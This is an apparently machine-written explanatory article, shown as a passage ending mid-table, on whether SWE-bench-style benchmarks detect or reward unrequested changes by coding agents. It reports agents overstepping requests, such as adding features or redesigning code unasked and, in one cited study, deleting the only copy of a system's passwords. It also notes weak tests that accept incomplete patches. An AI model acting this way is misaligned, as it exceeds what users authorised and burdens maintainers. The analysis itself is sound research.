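# Why coding agent benchmarks may reward unrequested changes

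## How coding agents are graded

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code in a repository (a software project's files and their history) over many steps. Someone gives it a request in ordinary language, often a bug report, and it returns a patch, the full set of changes it made to the code. Companies and researchers compare coding agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of such requests, each with an automatic procedure for deciding whether a patch succeeds. The procedure is usually a set of tests, short programs that run part of the software and check the result. If all the tests pass, the patch counts as a success, regardless of what else it changes.

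An agent asked to fix one bug may also rename variables, rewrite a neighbouring function or add an option that nobody wanted, and the developers who take over the code then have to read and maintain these changes. Test-based grading might fail to detect such changes, or it might give higher scores to agents that make them. Determining which requires some detail about how the grading works.

### One task from start to finish

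Many current benchmarks follow the pattern of *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its 2,294 tasks from the public records of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers host and discuss code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and edited the project's test files. Then they ran the tests with and without each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass.

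One of the resulting tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue complains that Django's login function queries the database even when there is no username to look up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the developer patch, the human-written change that originally resolved the issue (also called the gold patch). It adds two lines to one file:

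```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The function now stops before it reaches the database. A coding agent with this task receives the text of the issue and Django's code as it stood before the fix. It receives neither the developer patch nor the tests. It can search the files, edit them and run the code, and when it finishes, the difference between the old files and the new ones is its patch. (The models of 2023 had no such tools: they received a selection of files and wrote the patch in one go.)

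A separate program, the grader, then takes a clean copy of the repository at the same starting point, installs it, adds the developer's tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. It compares the results with two lists that the benchmark's makers prepared in advance. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the developer patch and pass after it, so they check the requested fix. For the Django task, a suitable test would attempt a login without a username and count the database queries, which should fall from one in the old code to none in the repaired code. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developer patch, and they catch damage to existing behaviour, such as a fix that locks out ordinary users. The two lists together are the task tests. The agent resolves the task only if every task test passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. Leaderboards show the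 resolve rate, which is the share of tasks an agent resolves.

Jimenez and colleagues report that tasks have a median of one fail-to-pass test, which checks the fix, and 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check old behaviour. All of these tests come from the test files that the original developer edited, as Brand and Denain also note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). An edit in a distant part of the repository therefore affects the score only if the tests in those few files exercise it.

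The developer patch is used mainly before grading begins. Running the tests without it and then with it produces the two lists, and the listed tests passing with it shows that the task has at least one solution. The grader stores those results, so it does not need to run the developer patch again, and it never compares the agent's patch with the developer's. Jimenez and colleagues wanted models to be free to solve the task differently, since a model may find a good solution that the developer did not.

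The score depends only on test results, so it ignores how many lines and files a patch changes and the hour a maintainer might need to review it. New behaviour affects the score only if a task test runs into it. Jimenez and colleagues sorted patches into six outcomes, according to how many tests of the fix and how many tests of existing behaviour passed. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks something old is "Breaking Resolved", and one that changes no test result is a "No-Op"; both score zero. The six outcomes cover every combination of results, but a two-line patch and a 200-line patch fall under the same one if the same tests pass.

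*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) uses "resolved" to mean only that the benchmark accepted the run. A maintainer may still reject the patch, and the tests may not cover all the behaviour that matters. The makers of SWE-bench had already warned that passing tests was insufficient, because model-written code was often less readable, efficient or comprehensive than human code.

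### Three benchmarks and their standing

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Its tasks are small. According to Brand and Denain, the reviewers estimated that 39% would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% under an hour, and the developer patches in those two groups average 5 and 14 changed lines. Even a modest unrequested edit makes up much of the patch when the fix is only five lines. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting results that month, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training, but researchers still use the benchmark.

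SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and made 731 public. The developers' patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The grading is the same, but along with the issue the agent receives a list of requirements written by people and any function names the tests depend on. OpenAI reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the same article, OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark because it judged about 30% of the tasks broken. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a successor, SWE-Bench Pro V2.

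DeepSWE is newer and smaller. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes it as 113 original tasks across 91 repositories and five programming languages. Its reference solutions were newly written and never entered the projects' public histories, so models are less likely to have seen them. DeepSWE remains in use. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which announced a rival benchmark in October, compares that benchmark with DeepSWE v1.1, and Cognition finds that its own tasks separate strong models from weak ones more clearly. A coding agent trained by reinforcement learning is also called DeepSWE.

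### Automated program repair

Researchers judged patches by tests long before coding agents existed. Automated program repair is the study of software that fixes bugs without a programmer. A repair tool usually starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails, then searches for a change that makes every test pass. Researchers in the field built collections of bugs for this purpose, including Defects4J, a database of real faults in Java programs that René Just, Darioush Jalali and Michael Ernst published in 2014.

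SWE-bench has the same structure as the older program repair collections. A failing test represents the bug, and the passing tests represent the behaviour worth keeping. But SWE-bench presents far more surrounding code. It also gives the patch-writer different information. A repair tool normally has the tests while it searches for a patch, whereas a coding agent has a prose description and has to guess what the tests will check. Jimenez and colleagues named work on program repair with language models as the closest to their own, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites two studies that treat SWE-bench as a repair benchmark.

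Researchers in automated program repair use the term "overfitting patch" for a patch that passes every available test but is wrong on behaviour the tests do not check. Unrequested changes are only partly comparable, because they may work correctly and still be unwanted.

### What people do with a score

A benchmark's blind spots matter because people act on its results in at least three ways. In each case, the score can favour some editing habits over others.

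Ranking is the most visible use of benchmark scores. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified became a standard metric in the release of leading models. It also tracked progress on this kind of coding task under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, put SWE-bench Pro on its public dashboard and ran every model in the same setup, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Rankings influence agents indirectly, because a high place attracts attention and customers.

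People also use scores to choose a model for a product, the software around the model, or a research method, and they adopt the editing habits of whatever they choose. The software around the model, known as a scaffold or harness, determines which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work it can see. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%. Replit, a platform on which people build software by making requests to an agent, selects its models with its own benchmark. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes how a second agent operates the finished product in a browser and works through test plans, and the build passes only if every plan does. Researchers use scores to compare methods. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents that modify themselves on 60 tasks from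 SWE-bench Pro, and also draws on 50 from SWE-bench Verified.

In training, the score directly affects how the model changes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and is then adjusted to make high-reward attempts more likely. Task tests provide a convenient reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, without a person judging each attempt. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work that used tasks in this format for both reinforcement learning and evaluation, and SWE-Gym, a collection of very similar tasks, began as a training environment. Any bias in the grading would probably have the most effect in training, since each batch of attempts can strengthen a habit a little, while people who rank or buy agents only choose among those that already exist.

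### Two claims about unrequested changes

The complaint that benchmarks encourage agents to do too much contains two claims, and they need different evidence.

When a benchmark scores a patch only by its test results, unrequested changes affect the score only if they change those results. Two patches with the same results on the task's tests receive the same score, even if one contains changes that the task neither asks for nor reasonably implies. However, if an extra edit breaks even one pass-to-pass test, the agent fails the whole task.

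The strong claim is that grading rewards unrequested changes, so that an agent that makes them scores higher than it otherwise would. For a given agent and task, write

Δ = Pr(pass, with unrequested changes) − Pr(pass, without them).

The strong claim is that Δ is positive on average over a benchmark's tasks. The weak claim leaves the sign of Δ open. Rewording a comment changes no test result, so Δ is zero. If the agent also tidies a neighbouring function, it may break something that a pass-to-pass test covers, and then Δ is negative. Δ is positive when the addition happens to supply behaviour that the hidden tests check but the description leaves out. Extra work can also make an agent fail without breaking anything, by using up its limited number of turns. Deng and colleagues stopped their agents after 50 turns.

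Suppose an agent would resolve 60 of 100 tasks by making only the requested changes. If a habit of making extra edits breaks an old test on three of those tasks and satisfies an unmentioned requirement on one of the other 40, the agent resolves 58, so the habit lowers its score even with a perfectly blind grader. If the habit instead breaks an old test on one task and satisfies an unmentioned requirement on three, the agent resolves 62. Similarly, in training, the average push towards extra edits depends on whether attempts with them earn more reward than attempts without them. When Δ is zero, there is no steady push in either direction. The weak claim still matters in practice in that case, because the grading would not correct an agent that picked up the habit elsewhere, such as from the code it learned from.

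Measurements of patch size suggest that grading can fail to detect unrequested changes without rewarding them. In 2023, when grading missed these changes just as it does now, models wrote shorter patches than developers did. Claude 2's patches averaged 19.6 lines, compared with 44.1 for the developers' patches on the same tasks, and Jimenez and colleagues remarked that the developers often made wider structural improvements beyond the issue. But those models were weak, and nobody had yet spent years improving models against this kind of score, so the figures are little evidence of how selecting for high scores changes models over time.

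The newer data are more mixed. Shayanfar and colleagues ran three Claude and three Qwen models, each family in its own scaffold, on 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. About 54% of Claude Opus 4.6's successful patches touched roughly as many files as the developer patch, while roughly 60 to 70% of the Qwen models' successful patches touched more than twice as many. Patches of both sizes can evidently pass. But these figures cover only successful runs, and each model succeeded on a different set of tasks, so they can't be used to determine whether larger patches passed more often. File counts also don't distinguish extra files that the fix needed from those it didn't. Estimating Δ would require holding the agent and the task fixed and varying only the unrequested edits.

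## What counts as an unrequested change

An unrequested change is one that the task neither asks for nor reasonably implies. Most disagreements are about what a task implies, because people rarely write down everything a competent developer would do to complete it. For example, a bug report may describe one wrong result without mentioning the test that the project expects with every fix.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, counts a change as unrequested if the user did not ask for it or if it touched files unrelated to the instructions. A language model classified nearly 43,000 sessions with the company's coding assistant and flagged such changes in 6.6% of them. This figure is rough because the team aimed for at least 80% of the classifier's flags to be correct, and it counted some "excessive editing" separately as a failure to follow instructions. The definition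 also does not specify which unmentioned changes a request implies.

### What a task implies

A task implies an edit when the requested change would be incomplete or broken without it. If a fix adds a required argument to a function, every call to that function has to supply it. A testing handout from Google points out that changing an argument's type in a public method can require editing dozens of files at once. Those edits are in scope even if the request mentions only the method.

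A project's conventions can also bring an edit into scope. Some projects require a changelog entry or a test with each fix, which an agent can learn from the contributor guide or recent commits (recorded sets of changes). An edit is in scope if a careful developer could infer the need for it from the request and the repository before starting work. A hidden test that checks for an extra feature doesn't make that feature part of the request.

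An agent may need to read a file that it should not change, such as the code that routes web requests. In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort files into those an agent may edit, those it should only inspect, those it must change and those it must leave alone. They ran one agent on 40 maintenance tasks from a company's repository, with and without a list of these roles. With the list, unexpected edits fell from 56 to 22, and missed expected edits fell from 62 to 34. This was a pilot with one run per task and condition, but it suggests that misreading a task's scope can make an agent do both too much and too little. An agent that only edited less would miss more of the expected changes.

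In everyday use, unrequested changes are often easy to recognize. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes agents that changed code when asked a question about it, and agents that added infrastructure or redesigned the architecture when the task was narrow.

### Four things it is often confused with

A large patch may contain nothing unrequested, as the argument-type example shows, and a one-line patch can change a default setting that nobody mentioned. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for developers who submit changes (changelists, or CLs) for review, says that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 is usually too large. But it uses "small" mainly to mean focused, and it warns against relying on line counts.

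An edit is unneeded if reverting it doesn't make any task test fail. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a function, `parse_date`, that raises an error on an empty string when it should return `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The developer's fix takes two lines. An agent submits four edits: the fix, a check on the input's type, a logging line left over from debugging, and a renamed local variable. Only reverting the fix makes the task test fail, so the other three edits are unneeded.

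Those three are also unrequested, but unneeded edits and unrequested edits are often not the same. If the task tests never run a particular caller, the edit that updates that caller counts as unneeded, even though the program would break without it. Goel and colleagues applied the same check to developers' own patches on SWE-bench Verified and found that 434 of 1,317 code edits were not needed to pass the task tests. When they tried extra inputs on 432 of those, reverting the edit changed the program's behaviour in 363 cases, which the task tests had missed. The extra inputs cannot establish whether the task called for that behaviour.

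A change can differ from the developer patch without being unrequested. Two developers may fix the same bug in different places, one by rejecting a bad value where it enters the program and the other by rejecting it where it causes the crash.

Finally, an agent can write a faultless patch and still do harm that the patch doesn't show. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies actions beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting the only copy of a system's passwords while tidying a folder.

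### Hard cases

A regression test checks that a repaired bug does not come back. Google expects related tests in the same change as the fix, and Eun and colleagues use regression tests as their example of something a task can require without mentioning it. So in most projects, a bug report calls for a regression test but not for rewriting the rest of the test file. Test-based grading cannot detect whether an agent added only the regression test or also rewrote the rest of the file. Goel and colleagues explain that SWE-bench's grader resets the test files before it runs them, so the agent's own tests never affect its score.

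Now suppose that a similar function, `parse_time`, has the same fault. If the bug report is about empty strings crashing the date and time functions, both fixes are in scope. If it mentions only `parse_date`, fixing `parse_time` is unrequested on a strict reading, but reviewers could reasonably disagree. One might want both fixed now to avoid a second bug report, while another might first want to check whether other code relies on the error that `parse_time` raises. The agent can avoid the dispute by leaving `parse_time` alone and mentioning the fault in its summary.

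An unrequested change can be harmless, as renaming a local variable usually is. If a bug fix doesn't depend on the new name, the rename is unrequested, but few reviewers would reject the patch over it. Google allows small cleanups like this inside a bug fix, but recommends a separate change for most refactoring, which means restructuring code without altering what it does. Whether a rename counts as unrequested can depend on the bug. *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (Herzig and Zeller) counts renaming a method as part of the fix if its misleading name caused the bug.

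Error handling is more dangerous, because an unrequested change can hide inside a requested one. An agent might repair `parse_date` like this:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    try:
        return parse(text)
    except ValueError:
        return None
```

The function now returns `None` for an empty string, as requested. It also returns `None` for 31 February, where the old code raised an error, so a typing mistake can now go unnoticed in the rest of the program. The task's test passes with the edit and fails without it, so the edit counts as needed. Most reviewers would probably still object, unless the request had asked for `None` on every invalid date. Among the agents' unneeded edits, Goel and colleagues also found code that suppressed errors on nearby inputs.

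The hardest case to classify may be a refactoring that keeps the fix from being ugly. A bug might need the same check in five places unless the developer first merges them into one function. At Google, the developer can submit the refactoring first and the fix afterwards. An agent on a benchmark submits a single patch, so it must either include the refactoring or skip it. Some reviewers would consider the refactoring implied by the request, because five copies of a check are hard to maintain. Others would accept the repetition because it makes the fix easier to verify.

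A task from astropy, a Python library for astronomers, shows how easily people can disagree about such judgements. The task was to add an argument, `header_rows`, to the code that writes tables in one text format. According to *Adversarial Review* (2026), an agent working alone solved it in 24 lines. The paper also tested a setup in which a reviewer model questions the agent's plan and a critic model can reject the questions. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic allowed the question. The agent then wrote a 32-line patch that also removed a class variable and added a `read()` method, and the patch failed the hidden tests. *Adversarial Review* treats both extra changes as scope creep, but a maintainer could argue that a new option for writing tables implies being able to read them back. The failed tests show that the patch was faulty, but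 they don't settle whether reading was in scope.

*A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold et al., 2020) measures how often people disagree about which changes belong to a bug fix. Four people independently labelled each changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects, using labels such as bug fix, refactoring and unrelated improvement. For 14.3% of the changed lines in production code (the program itself, without its tests and examples), at least one person chose bug fix but no label got three of the four votes. Most of these disagreements were about whether the line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement.

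Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. Herbold and colleagues estimate that a labeller mislabels a production line by accident with probability p = 0.09. The chance that exactly two of four people slip on the same line is then

6p²(1 − p)² ≈ 0.04,

or about 4% of lines. The labellers had programming experience but were mostly judging other people's projects, so maintainers might agree more often. Still, any benchmark that labels changes as unrequested should expect a band of cases on which competent people differ.

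### Three notions of a minimal patch

Because scope is hard to judge, one could instead use a mechanical standard that requires a patch to be no bigger than necessary. Goel and colleagues distinguish three versions of this standard. Each depends on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether the program's behaviour is acceptable, which is usually a test suite.

The global minimum is the patch with the fewest edits among all those the oracle accepts. Finding it means searching combinations of edits, and *n* candidate edits have 2ⁿ combinations. With only 20 candidates, that is more than a million possible test runs, and a real repository has far more than 20 places to edit. The global minimum also might not be useful, because if the tests are weak, it may be a patch that hard-codes the answer they check.

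A patch is 1-minimal if removing any single edit makes the oracle reject it. Checking this takes much less compute because it needs only one test run per edit, or four for the `parse_date` patch. Delta debugging, an older technique that removes pieces of an input or a change and reruns the tests, can also shrink a patch until it is 1-minimal. Goel and colleagues base their measure, necessity precision, on 1-minimality. It is the share of a patch's edits whose removal makes a task test fail, so the `parse_date` patch scores 1/4 and a 1-minimal patch scores 1.

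A 1-minimal patch may still contain unrequested changes that can only be reverted together. If an agent renames a function and updates its only caller, reverting either edit alone breaks the program, so both appear needed, even though reverting both would restore working code. The result also depends on how one divides the patch, since a fix and a rename on neighbouring lines may count as one edit. Making a patch 1-minimal can also remove changes that the tests don't check, such as a changelog entry or the update to an untested caller.

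The semantic minimum is the smallest change in a program's behaviour that satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. By this standard, a rename across 40 files changes nothing, while replacing `<` with `<=` may change a great deal. This measure is closer to what worries people about unexpected behaviour, but it ignores the time a reviewer spends reading the 40 files. Finding the minimum also requires a constraint solver, a program that searches for solutions to a set of logical conditions. The larger obstacle is that few projects have a written specification. Researchers often use tests instead, which can produce patches that overfit the tests.

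None of the three standards takes the request into account. They can help a reviewer find edits worth questioning, but someone still has to read the task to decide whether those edits belong.

### Developers mix purposes too

Developers often do several things at once, so the developer patch is an imperfect alternative, even though it shows how someone who knew the project handled the issue. In 2013, Herzig and Zeller introduced the term "tangled" for a commit that combines separate purposes, such as a bug fix, a new feature and cleanup. In one commit message from their material, a developer reports fixing an issue and adds, "Also contains some formatting and cleanup."

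Researchers who examined more than 7,000 commits by hand in five open-source Java projects found that between 7% and 20% of bug fixes were tangled, depending on the project. These are lower bounds, because the researchers left a commit unclassified whenever they had any doubt. By Herbold and colleagues' count, they left 2,498 of 3,047 bug-fixing commits unclassified. Of the 549 they could classify, 298 were tangled, which is more than half. The true share is probably lower, since tangling is easy to spot when the commit message mentions the extra work.

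According to the line-by-line labels in Herbold and colleagues' study, only 25% of the changed lines in bug-fixing commits repaired the bug, while 40% changed tests and 14% changed documentation. They call much of this mixing benign, and adding a test with a fix is good practice. In production code, 49% of the changed lines repaired the bug, and the labellers agreed that 3.7% were refactoring and 0.6% were unrelated improvements. The lines they disagreed on may include many more of both. Depending on how one resolves those disagreements, between 12% and 35% of the bugs had fixes that included refactoring or unrelated improvements.

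Herzig and Zeller cite a similar, older result. Valentin Dallmeier reduced the bug fixes in two open-source projects to changes that were enough to make the tests pass, and on average only half of the changed statements remained. Some of the discarded statements may have been useful in ways the tests did not cover, so the figure may overstate how much was extra.

Defects4J removed unrelated changes from its bug fixes by hand, but the developer patches in SWE-bench often include improvements beyond those requested in the issue. If an agent made only the requested fix, its patch would look incomplete compared with the developer's, even though reproducing the developer's patch exactly would mean making unrequested changes.

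Herzig and Zeller considered tangled changes natural and did not think developers should stop making them. A maintainer who tidies a function while fixing it has the authority to decide that the tidying belongs in the project. A coding agent working from a bug report doesn't have that authority unless the request or the project's conventions provide it.

### What large changes cost reviewers

Someone has to read every edit in a patch, whether or not the task needed it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg et al., 2018) studied about 9 million reviewed changes at Google, where the median change was 24 lines. Small changes typically received their first feedback in less than an hour, and very large ones in about five hours. The average number of comments rose with size to 12.5 on changes of about 1,250 lines, which is only one comment per hundred lines. The paper also cites earlier studies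 in which larger changes took longer to review and drew fewer useful comments.

These are correlations, and large changes are often harder for other reasons. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase et al., 2018) comes closer to isolating the effect of mixing purposes. It describes a controlled experiment that compared reviews of mixed changes with reviews of the same work split into separate parts. Splitting led to fewer false positives, meaning complaints about sound code. The experiment also examined defects found and time spent, but the benefit it reports is the drop in false positives. It supports the view that mixed changes mislead reviewers, but gives less reason to think that splitting them helps reviewers catch more bugs.

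Google lets reviewers reject a change solely because it is too large, and warns authors in its guide that splitting up a large change afterwards can be a lot of work. With a coding agent, that work often falls to the person who made the request. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, developers took over from the agent in 13.3% of episodes where it had exceeded the request, a higher rate than for any other kind of problem. According to the paper, this is probably because clicking "undo" is easier than telling the agent which changes to take back.

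## What a test suite can and cannot check

A test suite can detect only edits that change the results it checks, so it can miss edits that a reviewer could see in the patch. Test-suite adequacy is how far passing the tests justifies concluding that a program is correct. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly to learn which bugs tests miss, but their work also explains why tests miss unrequested changes.

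### When passing tests shows correctness

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Such tests have to satisfy a criterion, a rule for what counts as thorough testing, that has two properties.

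*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) explains two properties of a test criterion, reliability and validity. A criterion is reliable if a program that passes one test set satisfying it passes all such sets. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion would reveal it. If a criterion has both properties, a program that passes one test set satisfying it has no errors, because any error would make the program fail another such set, and reliability rules that out.

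Running a program on every possible input would meet both requirements, but most programs have far too many inputs. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon recognized that no computable rule meets both requirements in general, and turned to practical approximations. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a rule that permits only easy inputs is reliable for a buggy program if the bug never shows on those inputs, because the program will pass every test set the rule permits.

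*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the task tests in SWE-bench come from pull requests, where a developer wrote them to check one particular patch. Nobody chose them to separate every correct patch from every incorrect one.

### Coverage

The most common approximation is coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute. Statement coverage counts the statements that run. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions, such as both results of an `if`. Path coverage counts complete routes through the program, which quickly becomes impractical because ten independent `if` statements in a row give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that testing every statement, condition or path is usually not enough.

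A faulty line of code can pass a test if it works for the tested value but fails for others. In one Django task, the program has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developer patch converts the password to text first. Yu, Cao and colleagues found 25 accepted patches that left out the conversion. The test ran the faulty line but still passed because its password, "secret", was already text.

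A test can also run the right code but check too little of the result. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) describes another Django task, in which looping over a paginator should produce page objects instead of plain lists. The test converts each result to a list before comparing the contents, so it passes either way.

Coverage also can't reveal code that is missing. A third Django task changes the output of `escape()`, which replaces special characters in text. Another function, `urlize()`, depends on that output when it turns web addresses into links. The developer updated both functions, but one agent updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed the tests. Even a test suite that ran every line of the agent's patch could have missed the problem.

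High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a patch is correct, while low coverage is good evidence that the tests leave something out. Li and colleagues managed to write useful extra tests for 211 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In those tasks, the original tests ran an average of only 40.8% of the lines around the fix. An agent that adds a function no test calls lowers the coverage of its own patch, but SWE-bench doesn't measure coverage, so this doesn't affect the agent's score.

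### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks more directly whether tests catch mistakes. A tool plants a small bug in the program, for example by changing `>` to `>=`, and reruns the tests. The altered program is called a mutant, and the tests kill it if at least one of them fails. After repeating this many times, the tool computes

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

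An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can kill it. If a tool makes 200 mutants, 20 are equivalent and the tests kill 135, the score is 135/180, or 75%. No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so in practice the denominator is an estimate.

Li and colleagues altered the developer patches in SWE-bench Verified by applying 32 standard kinds of mutation and by having a language model write ten subtly wrong versions of each fix. At least one standard mutation passed the tests in only 50 of the 500 tasks, but at least one of the model's versions passed in 380. In total, the tests accepted an altered fix in 77% of tasks. The model could read the tests and was told to write versions likely to pass them, so this figure measures how many tasks have gaps in their tests. Agents' patches pass because of those gaps much less often. When the researchers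 added tests to close the gaps and regraded ten leading agents, resolve rates fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Yu, Cao and colleagues used a similar method on 30 agents and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches, about 20%.

These two studies provide a lot of evidence about incorrect fixes but little about unrequested changes. Li and colleagues kept only mutants that changed the same places as the developer patch and nowhere else. SWE-ABS discarded mutants that a panel of three language models considered irrelevant to the issue. The resulting tests mostly check whether the requested fix works.

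Goel and colleagues planted bugs in the agents' own patches instead, which let them compare needed edits with unneeded ones. Across 271 tasks, the task tests caught 83.4% of the bugs in needed code and 31.2% of those in unneeded code. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since an edit counts as unneeded only if the task tests still pass without it. Even so, the low catch rate for unneeded code means that a bug there usually doesn't change the agent's score.

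### The oracle problem

A test needs an expected result as well as an input, and the correct result is often hard to determine. This difficulty is called the oracle problem. A developer who writes a test by hand supplies the expected result, but when a tool generates thousands of tests, nobody has worked out the results in advance.

Researchers who study SWE-bench usually work around this problem by using the developer patch as the oracle. They run the program on the same input with the developer patch and with the agent's patch, then investigate any difference in the results. This takes little effort, but it can treat the developer's choices as requirements even where the issue doesn't specify them. A difference may mean that the agent left something out, that the agent or the developer added something, or that the two chose different reasonable solutions.

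### Broken behaviour and added behaviour

Suppose a shop's software contains a function that formats prices:

```python
def format_price(amount, decimals=2):
    return f"{amount:.{decimals}f}"
```

A bug report says that the function crashes when the price is missing, and asks for an empty string instead. An agent submits this:

```python
def format_price(amount, decimals=0, currency=""):
    if amount is None:
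        return ""
    return currency + f"{amount:.{decimals}f}"
```

The two lines that handle `None` are the requested fix. The agent has also added an optional `currency` parameter and changed the default number of decimals from two to zero. Suppose there are three task tests, the first of them fail-to-pass and the other two pass-to-pass:

| Call | Expected result | Result with the agent's patch |
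|---|---|---|
| `format_price(None)` | `""` | `""` (pass) |
| `format_price(3.14159, decimals=3)` | `"3.142"` | `"3.142"` (pass) |
| `format_price(5)` | `"5.00"` | `"5"` (fail) |

The third test catches the changed default only because it happens to rely on that default. If every old test had specified the number of decimals, the patch would have passed, and prices throughout the shop would have lost their cents.

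None of the tests can detect the new `currency` parameter. A pass-to-pass test has to pass on the old code, where any call that mentions `currency` raises an error. A fail-to-pass test has to pass with the developer patch, which doesn't have the parameter either. The agent's addition incorrectly formats a refund of five dollars as "$-5", but the task tests would pass whether or not the feature worked, or if it were absent.

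Pass-to-pass tests can catch an addition if it breaks existing behavior. If the agent had put `currency` before `decimals`, a test that called `format_price(3.14159, 3)` would have failed, because the 3 would have been passed as `currency`. If an existing test checks that the program rejects a certain input, an agent that makes the program accept it will also fail that test.

An extra edit can make a test fail only if the task tests check an input on which the edit changes the program's behaviour. If the edit breaks old behaviour, those inputs include calls that people were already making, and developers had reasons to test some of them. An edit that adds new behaviour mostly affects calls that the old program couldn't handle, and the task tests check almost none of those. The weak claim, that grading fails to detect unrequested changes, rests mainly on this difference.

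SWE-bench often misses even broken behaviour, because it runs only the test files that the developer edited. If the shop's invoices also use `format_price`, their tests are probably in another file. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developer tests in each repository on 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developer patch passed, not counting tests of coding style. Correcting for this lowered the agents' resolve rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Running every test file would fix this part of the problem but take more computing time, and it would do little about unrequested additions.

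### Generating extra tests for accepted patches

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that writes new tests for patches that have already passed. The tool gives a language model the issue, the original tests and the repository's code, and the model chooses where new tests belong and writes them. The researchers ran these tests on the developer patch and on the accepted patches from dozens of agents. Where the results differed, two of them read the tests and the patches to decide whether the original tests had been too weak.

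They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench with 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes. They also found 345 patches that the benchmarks had wrongly accepted, partly because of weak tests and partly because the code that reads test results from the grader's printed output had misread some tests' names. Their new tests exposed 170 of these patches on Lite and 92 on Verified. Repairing the code exposed 64 on Lite and 79 on Verified, and some patches appear in both counts.

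The corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on Lite and 11 of the 45 on Verified. A few wrongly accepted patches can decide a close ranking. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, and an agent called devlo had 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

UTBoost's results don't distinguish patches that lack required behaviour from patches that add unrequested behaviour. The example that Yu, Zhu and colleagues discuss in detail is an incomplete fix to Seaborn, a plotting library that was supposed to ignore missing data when fitting a curve. One agent removed missing values from each coordinate separately and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths, so its code failed whenever a point lacked only one coordinate. The original test didn't catch this because its points with missing data lacked both coordinates.

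Most of the other wrong patches probably resemble this one. The model wrote its tests from the issue and the existing code, without seeing the agents' patches, so the tests were unlikely to try an option that an agent had added without being asked. The 345 patches are good evidence that tests accept incomplete fixes, but they can't show how many accepted patches made unrequested changes.

UTBoost also misses many faults. Li and colleagues reran it on ten newer agents, where it rejected 129 accepted patches. Their own method rejected 329, including only 14 of those 129.

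### Comparing accepted patches with developer patches

PatchDiff, a tool built by Wang and colleagues, is better suited to finding additions because it shows a language model both patches. It first looks for functions that the developer tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. For up to ten of these functions, it prompts the model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. Either patch can be the one that fails. The tool reruns each promising test 20 times with each patch to discard tests whose results vary by chance.

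PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the 877 accepted patches. The researchers then compared 77 of these patches with the developers' by hand, and sorted them by the cause of the difference:

| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behaviour, in different ways | 36 |
| Only the agent's patch changes the behaviour | 21 |
| The two patches have no change in common | 16 |
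| Only the developer patch changes the behaviour | 4 |

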